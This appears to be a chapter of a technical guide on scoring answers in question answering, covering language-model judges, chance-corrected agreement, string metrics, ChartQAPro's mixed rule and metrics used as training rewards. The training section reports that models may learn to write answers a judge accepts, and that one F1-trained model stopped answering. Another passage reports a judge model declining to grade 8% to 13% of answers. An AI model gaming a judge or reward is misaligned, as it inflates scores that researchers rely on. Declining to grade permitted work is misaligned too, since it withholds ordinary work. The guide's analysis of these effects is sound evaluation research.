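Combining judges helps only if they make different mistakes, because a vote cannot correct an error that most of the judges make. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two judges each agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but they shared about two-thirds of their errors. Both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5.

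### Fixing and publishing the judge

Defenders of these judges usually reply that every metric makes errors, and that a judge's errors can be measured if it is fixed and published. Zhang fixes the judge model, its reasoning effort and its output format, and asks anyone who reports a score to name the judge and its provider. Others can then run the same judge on the same answers and check a sample by hand to estimate how often it is wrong.

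Those error rates can even correct the score. Let d be the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and q the share of all answers that it accepts. Then:

true accuracy = (q − f) / (1 − d − f)

In the legal example, d is 10.8 / 72.0 = 0.15, f is 0.9 / 28.0 = 0.032 and q is 0.621. The formula gives 0.72, which is the accuracy people had already measured for GPT-4o. If the same judge scored another system at 0.70 with the same error rates, that system's true accuracy would be about 0.82, and its lead over GPT-4o would grow from 8 points to 10.

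The correction fails if the error rates depend on the system. *CulturalRiddles* found its judges lenient on the strongest models in particular, so an error rate measured on one model may not hold for another. The same judge also gives slightly different scores between runs. Feng and colleagues ran three judges twice on the same answers and found average differences of 0.016 to 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1.

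Keeping the judge fixed can be difficult because companies may change a hosted model without notice. Feng's team recorded the system fingerprint, an identifier that the provider returns with each response, and confirmed that it stayed the same throughout their main test. Replacing the judge can also change which answers get a score. With the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Terra declined to grade 8% to 13% of the answers.

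Researchers can measure a judge's errors if the judge is published, but few do. Of the 61 papers in Ilia and Aziz's survey that scored answers automatically, only 14 compared the scores with human judgement.

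## Testing a metric and choosing one for a task

Every metric covered so far mis-scores some ordinary answers. The table below shows the scores that five of these metrics give to seven answer pairs. Exact match (EM) and F1 use SQuAD's normalisation, while NLS, ANLS and TLNLS only lower-case the strings.

| Reference | Candidate | Correct? | EM | F1 | NLS | ANLS | TLNLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
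| Guinness | Guiness | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Einstein | Albert Einstein | yes | 0 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Sweden | The country is Sweden | yes | 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.25 |
| New York City | NYC | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 1948 | 1949 | no | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| infrequent rain | rain | no | 0 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.60 |
| NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | no | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

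TLNLS gives "1949" a 0 because it switches to F1 when an answer consists mostly of digits. "NYC" gets 0.11 only because "nyc" and "new" share a first letter. That gives an NLS of 1/3, which TLNLS divides by the three words of the reference.

A cut-off can separate right answers from wrong ones only if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. No metric in the table meets this condition. The wrong answer "P is not equal to NP" scores at least 0.83 on all four graded metrics, while the right answer "NYC" scores at most 0.23. With the best possible cut-off, F1, NLS and ANLS each classify four of the seven pairs correctly, the same number as accepting every answer. TLNLS classifies five correctly, but only with a cut-off of about 0.1, which would accept nearly any answer in practice. Exact match rejects all seven pairs and so classifies three correctly.

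These pairs are deliberately awkward, so they show how each metric can fail but not how often. The failure rate depends on the questions and the systems, and measuring it requires comparing the metric's scores with human judgments of real answers.

### A test in six steps

1. Collect answers from the systems that the metric will compare, and set aside those that exactly match a reference.
2. Ask two people to label a random sample of the remaining answers as right or wrong, without showing them the system's name or the metric's score.
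3. Count false credit and false denial separately.
4. Choose any cut-off on half of the questions and measure the errors on the other half.
5. Correct the agreement between the metric and the people for chance.
6. Rank the systems by the metric and by the human labels, and compare the two orders.

Leaving out the exact matches is important because they raise any metric's agreement with people. If 80% of a system's answers match exactly and the metric scores only half of the rest correctly, it still agrees with people on 90% of all answers. The exact matches need a smaller, separate check, since normalisation can create false matches, such as "1.5 million" with "15 million".

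The sample also has to be chosen independently of the metrics being tested. The HeQ paper broke this rule by comparing F1 with TLNLS only on wrong answers with an F1 below 0.1.

Ilia and Aziz collected human labels for 100 answers from each combination of model and question set, and found that even a small number was enough to tell good scoring rules from bad ones. A sample of that size is not enough to separate two good rules, because with 100 labels, a measured error rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

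How well people agree with each other limits how well any metric can agree with them. In the same study, two annotators had a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88 on trivia questions but 0.75 on questions with more than one reading. For *CUS-QA*, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers of Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian to write questions about facts well known in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine but not elsewhere. Their annotators had an average kappa of 0.84 on whether an answer was correct, but only 0.58 on answers in English to questions about Czech photographs. Low agreement is a reason to clarify the instructions or the questions before testing a metric.

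### Counting the two errors separately

Libovický and colleagues also tested a language-model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, against their annotators. The table gives the average share of answers in each group, and the shares add up to 99% because of rounding.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 29% | 5% |
| Judge: incorrect | 4% | 61% |

The two errors almost cancel, so average accuracy is 34% by the judge's labels and 33% by people's. The judge's error rates have to be measured separately to see how far off it could be on other systems. It rejected 4 of every 33 correct answers, or 12%, and accepted 5 of every 66 wrong ones, or 8%. If those rates held for a system that answers 90% of the questions correctly, its accuracy by the judge's labels would be only 80%, because there would be many correct answers to reject and few wrong ones to accept.

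Metrics that give a graded score need a cut-off before anyone can count errors. If one half of the data is used to choose the cut-off and the other to test it, the halves should contain different questions, not just different answers. Libovický's team noticed that the judge made mistakes on the same questions whichever model had answered them, including some about the singer Karel Gott and the football club Baník Ostrava. If answers to one question fall into both halves, the cut-off is partly tested on questions that were used to choose it.

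The cut-off also has to fit human labels. Koc tuned the cut-off for edit similarity against exact match instead, so the resulting value of 0.95 merely reproduces exact match. An earlier, much smaller calibration with human ratings had pointed to 0.75, which Koc's result tables still use.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement is hard to interpret because two raters sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa removes the part that luck would explain:

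kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept the same share of "right" and "wrong" verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For the judge in the table above, observed agreement is 0.91 and chance agreement is 0.55, so kappa is 0.80, close to the 0.84 between the human annotators.

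Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated both figures for 21 language-model judges. These judges compared two responses rather than checking a short answer against a reference, so the values do not carry over, but the effect of correcting for chance does. On JudgeBench, where one of the two responses is objectively correct, GPT-4o agreed with the labels 66.7% of the time. Guessing gets 50%, and GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.31.

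On MT-Bench, where experts said which of two chatbot responses was better or called a tie, the study found raw agreement between 0.79 and 0.85 but kappa of only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper's summary, which gives raw agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 and kappa near 0.48, fits only the best judges.

Chance alone can't explain a gap that wide. The paper puts chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, so a raw agreement of 0.85 should give a kappa of 0.78. Ties are probably the cause, because the raw figure leaves out every comparison that the experts called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. The advice to report a chance-corrected figure still stands, but anyone who follows it should compute both figures on the same answers.

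One weakness of kappa is that it depends on the proportion of answers that are right. Suppose a judge rejects 12% of correct answers and accepts 8% of wrong ones. Its kappa is 0.79 if a third of the answers are right but 0.55 if 90% are, even though its error rates haven't changed. Kappas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare, and the two error rates should be reported with them.

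A judge that gives consistent verdicts can still be poor. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when they ran it again (a reliability of 0.992) but had a kappa of 0.29 on JudgeBench. A judge can also do well on one benchmark and badly on another. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

### Does the ranking change?

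Most people use a metric to find out which system is better, so how it ranks systems matters more than its error rates. Ilia and Aziz show that the ranking can be badly wrong. They ranked seven ways of estimating a language model's confidence in its answers. Each method's score was the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which it gave the right answer more confidence. The scores therefore depend on how answers are judged right or wrong.

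The table shows two of the seven estimates for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA. Semantic confidence measures how rarely the model's other sampled answers contradict the given answer, and entropy measures how much the model's answers vary. Scoring rules are called "good" or "poor" according to how well they agreed with the human labels.

| Who decides what is right | Semantic confidence: score | Rank | Entropy: score | Rank |
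|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.82 | 1 | 0.67 | 7 |
| Good scoring rules, average | 0.74 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 6.0 |
| Poor scoring rules, average | 0.71 | 6.3 | 0.96 | 1.3 |

The poor rules almost reversed the order. One likely reason is a length bias, which Ilia and Aziz cite from earlier work. A rule such as exact match marks long answers wrong, so an estimate that also gives long answers low confidence will seem to predict correctness well.

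Good agreement with people reduced errors in the ranking but did not eliminate them. Among rules that agreed with people about equally well, some reproduced the human ranking much better than others, depending on which answers they got wrong. Two rules with the same number of errors can bias scores in different directions if one mostly rejects correct answers and the other mostly accepts wrong ones. Rankings therefore need to be compared separately, even when kappa is high.

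### How far to trust graded string scores

CUS-QA offers the best evidence for string overlap. Its reference answers are short, about 20 characters on average in Czech and Slovak, and mostly noun phrases. Between 85% and 94% of the text questions or their answers name a place. The table shows how well each metric correlates with human judgement of correctness, first for ranking whole systems and then for judging single answers. chrF compares short runs of characters.

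| Metric | Text questions: systems | Text questions: answers | Image questions: systems | Image questions: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.73 | – | 0.67 | – |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| chrF | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Language-model judge | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Libovický and colleagues write that string-overlap metrics correlate above 0.85 with human judgements of correctness. In their table, only chrF does, although ROUGE-L also exceeds 0.85 when an answer must be true, relevant and coherent as well as correct. They attribute the high correlations to the names in the answers, which leave little room for rewording.

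The system-level figures are also weaker evidence than they appear. Only five models were compared on the text questions, and the best was often 15 to 20 points ahead of the others. With five systems, swapping two neighbours in the ranking still leaves a rank correlation of 0.9. A metric can therefore rank the systems almost correctly while misjudging many individual answers, and the second column of the table suggests that this happened here.

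He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?*, supply the case against. Their DSR-Bench asks models to carry out operations on data structures, the arrangements in which programs store information, and report the result. Each problem has one right answer, so accuracy is easy to measure. They also scored GPT-4.1's answers by Levenshtein similarity:

| Task | Accuracy | Levenshtein score |
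|---|---|---|
| Depth of a search tree | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Breadth-first traversal of a graph | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Operations on a skip list | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Building a red-black tree | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Merging disjoint sets | 0.06 | 0.75 |

The skip list and the disjoint sets have the same Levenshtein score, but GPT-4.1 was right more than three times as often on the skip list. Tree depth has the highest accuracy and the lowest Levenshtein score. Its answer is a single number, which can't be partly right, while a traversal is a long list in which many characters match even when the order is wrong.

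Matching formatting can also raise a wrong answer's score. In one of the paper's examples, the correct output is [1,3,6]. The answer [0,0,0] gets every number wrong, but its brackets and commas match, so three edits in seven characters give an NLS of 0.57, above the usual ANLS cut-off.

Comparing structures instead of characters did not fix this. An edit distance that counts whole nodes or links gave scores of 0.66, 0.66 and 0.67 on three harder tasks, although the accuracies were 0.14, 0.04 and 0. For this reason, He and colleagues report plain accuracy and keep the edit score as an option for comparing models on one task with outputs of similar length.

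DSR-Bench answers are longer and more regular than most answers to questions, so the inflation is probably smaller elsewhere. The two studies are still consistent with each other. A graded string score can rank clearly different systems on the same set of name-heavy questions, but it doesn't reliably show whether a single answer is right, and it can't compare tasks whose answers differ in length or format.

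### A rule for each type of answer

Since no single metric suits every answer, the safer choice is to score each type by its own rule.

| Type of answer | Suggested rule | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Name read from an image | ANLS, with exact match beside it | "Guiness" for "Guinness" gets 0 on exact match |
| Printed number or count | Same value after parsing | "12.25" equals "1225" once the point is gone |
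| Value estimated from a chart | Tolerance, such as 5% | 43 for 44 gets 0 on exact match |
| Date | Same day, month and year after parsing | A wrong year keeps most of its ANLS score |
| Identifier | Exact match, ignoring agreed separators | "INV-20481" for "INV-20418" has an NLS of 0.78 |
| Option, yes or no | Exact match | "increase" for "decrease" gets 0.75 on ANLS |
| List | One-to-one matching, each item by its own type | "July, June" for "June, July" has an NLS of 0.60 |
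| Free text | Language-model judge with the reference, tested against people | "two men" for "drug dealers" has an F1 of 0 |

ANLS is easiest to justify when answers are copied from printed text that the software may misread. *InfographicVQA* (2021) adopted it because more than 70% of its answers appear word for word in the image, and also reports exact accuracy. Reporting both shows how much of the score is partial credit. Exact match against a list of accepted names is safer on clean pages that models read almost perfectly, or where names are already available as text, with a judge for the remaining answers.

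Identifiers such as invoice numbers, telephone numbers and part codes deserve no partial credit, because an almost correct one identifies something else. A scoring program may ignore the spaces in a telephone number, but SQuAD's normaliser ignores too much, turning the version numbers "1.10" and "11.0" into the same string, "110".

Dates need parsing because people write them in many ways, and the scorer needs a stated convention for ambiguous strings such as "4/5/58". If the question asks only for the year, the scorer should compare only the year.

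For free-text answers, token F1 is still useful as a quick check that anyone can repeat, if every system gets the same prompt. It should not be used to rank systems with similar scores.

### ChartQAPro's mixed rule

Masry, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *ChartQAPro*, put this approach into practice. Their benchmark has 1,948 questions on 1,341 charts, and it combines four rules:

| Answer | Rule | Reference | Candidate | Score |
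|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Correct within 5% | 200 | 208 | 1 |
| Year | Exact match | 2008 | 2009 | 0 |
| Text | ANLS | Hospitals | Hospital | 0.89 |
| Multiple choice, true or false | Exact match | b | c | 0 |

The 5% margin is usual in chart question answering. *ChartAgent* (2025) lists ten earlier chart benchmarks and models that use it. It makes sense for a value that must be estimated from the height of a bar, but it is far too loose for years. If the correct answer were 2008, every year from 1908 to 2108 would pass.

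Vu, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images*, wrote the rule as a formula, which first checks for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, then for years, then for other numbers, and applies ANLS to everything else. A list's score is the average over its items. The benchmark has to record the type of each reference so that the scorer treats "2008" as a year and not as a number of hospitals.

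The mixed rule removes the worst errors but leaves some. The numeric margin is proportional to the reference, so a count below 20 has to be exact, while anything from 95 to 105 passes for a count of 100, even if the chart prints the number. Similarly, 52% passes for 50%, but 5.3% fails for 5%. A reference of 0 needs a special case because the formula would divide by zero. The text part keeps the faults of ANLS. ChartQAPro's answers average 6.7 characters, so one wrong letter lowers the score by about 0.15, while a label that differs from the right one by two letters can still earn most of the point.

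Having an error margin seems to matter more than its size. *ChartAgent* rescored the ten best models on ChartBench with other margins. Accuracy rose as the margin widened to 10% and 15%, but its own system ranked first at each margin. This suggests that first place on this benchmark doesn't depend on the exact margin, but it doesn't show whether the other models kept their order.

### Metrics as training rewards

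The choice of metric also matters when developers use the metric as a reward in reinforcement learning. Recent experiments have produced conflicting results about whether exact match or F1 works better.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to search Wikipedia and answer questions. They compared three rewards: exact match, F1, and F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for any response in the right format. They trained the model with each reward three times, using three random seeds. On seven benchmarks with 51,713 questions, the best run raised average exact match from 0.092 to 0.352. Exact match was the worst reward for every seed, even when it was also the evaluation metric.

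The training method may explain why. For each question, the model writes five responses, and the method reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all five are wrong, they all score 0 under exact match, and the model learns nothing from that question. Under F1, one partly matching response might score 0.5 while the others score 0. The average is then 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.2, so this response gets an advantage of (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.2 = 2 and the others get −0.5. A small model is seldom exactly right at first, so partial credit gives it far more to learn from.

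In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with larger models. The table gives average test scores over the same seven benchmarks.

| Reward | 7B model: exact match | 7B model: F1 | 3B model: exact match | 3B model: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

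The model trained on F1 did worse than the one trained on exact match, even when scored on F1. Its answers were slightly longer (2.85 against 2.42 on average), and in some phases of training it stopped answering. Xu and colleagues explain that a missing answer and a wrong one both earn zero, so the reward gave the model no incentive to answer. After they subtracted 0.1 for a response without a search and 0.1 for one without an answer, training on F1 gave better results than training on exact match.

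That explanation is incomplete, because a missing answer scores zero under exact match too, and F1 gives some credit for a partly right attempt. The table also has no version of exact match with the same penalties, so the final lead may come from the penalties and not from F1.

Jayadas and colleagues count two experiments in which F1 did better, their own and the one in *R1-Searcher* with a 7B model, and one in which it did worse. Their plain F1 reward had no protection against unanswered questions, yet the collapse did not occur. They conclude that neither model size nor a minimum reward explains the difference, and that the trigger is still unknown. A limitation of their study is that they picked the best checkpoint of each run on the same questions they used for the final scores.

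*MMSearch-R1* (2025) replaced exact match with GPT-4o's judgments when training a model that searches for answers to questions about images. Results improved on every dataset, which the paper attributes to GPT-4o not marking correct answers wrong. But GPT-4o also scored the final test with the same prompt, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to write answers that GPT-4o accepts.

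ANLS has also served as a training signal. In *Towards Escaping from Language Bias and OCR Error*, Fang, Zeng and colleagues (2022) credit an ANLS-based training loss with raising an earlier model's accuracy on TextVQA by 2.07 points, and they used the same loss on ST-VQA. ANLS is the official metric for ST-VQA, so a higher score can't show whether the answers became more correct or just closer in spelling.

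Whichever metric supplies the reward, a different one should measure the result, preferably backed by human labels on a sample.

### What to report

Two metrics with the same name can give different scores. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), for example, defines F1 on sets of words, so repeated words count once. "New York, New York" therefore scores 1 against "New York", compared with 0.67 if repeated words are counted. The paper's normalisation removes capitals and punctuation, but the paper does not mention removing articles. If articles are kept, "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40 against "Sweden", compared with 0.50 if they are removed.

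ChartQAPro scores vary in the same way. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) describes the full mixed rule but applies only the 5% formula, to the numerical questions. Vu and colleagues use the full rule but leave out the conversational questions. Neither result is comparable with the published leaderboard, and readers can tell only because both papers disclose these choices.

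For someone else to reproduce a score, a paper should give:

- the normalisation steps in order, or the script and its version;
- the formula, or the exact library function, with any cut-off and the treatment of scores that fall exactly on it;
- the number of references per question, and the rule for combining them;
- the treatment of empty answers, unanswerable questions and lists;
- the prompt that asked for the answers, and any step that shortened them before scoring;
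- for a judge, the model and provider, the full prompt, the reasoning setting and the date;
- the questions left out, and whether the average gives equal weight to questions or to categories;
- the size of the human-labelled sample, with the rates of false credit and false denial.

The raw answers are more useful than any item on this list because they let another researcher apply a different metric without rerunning the systems, as Hugging Face did when it rescored its stored DROP outputs.
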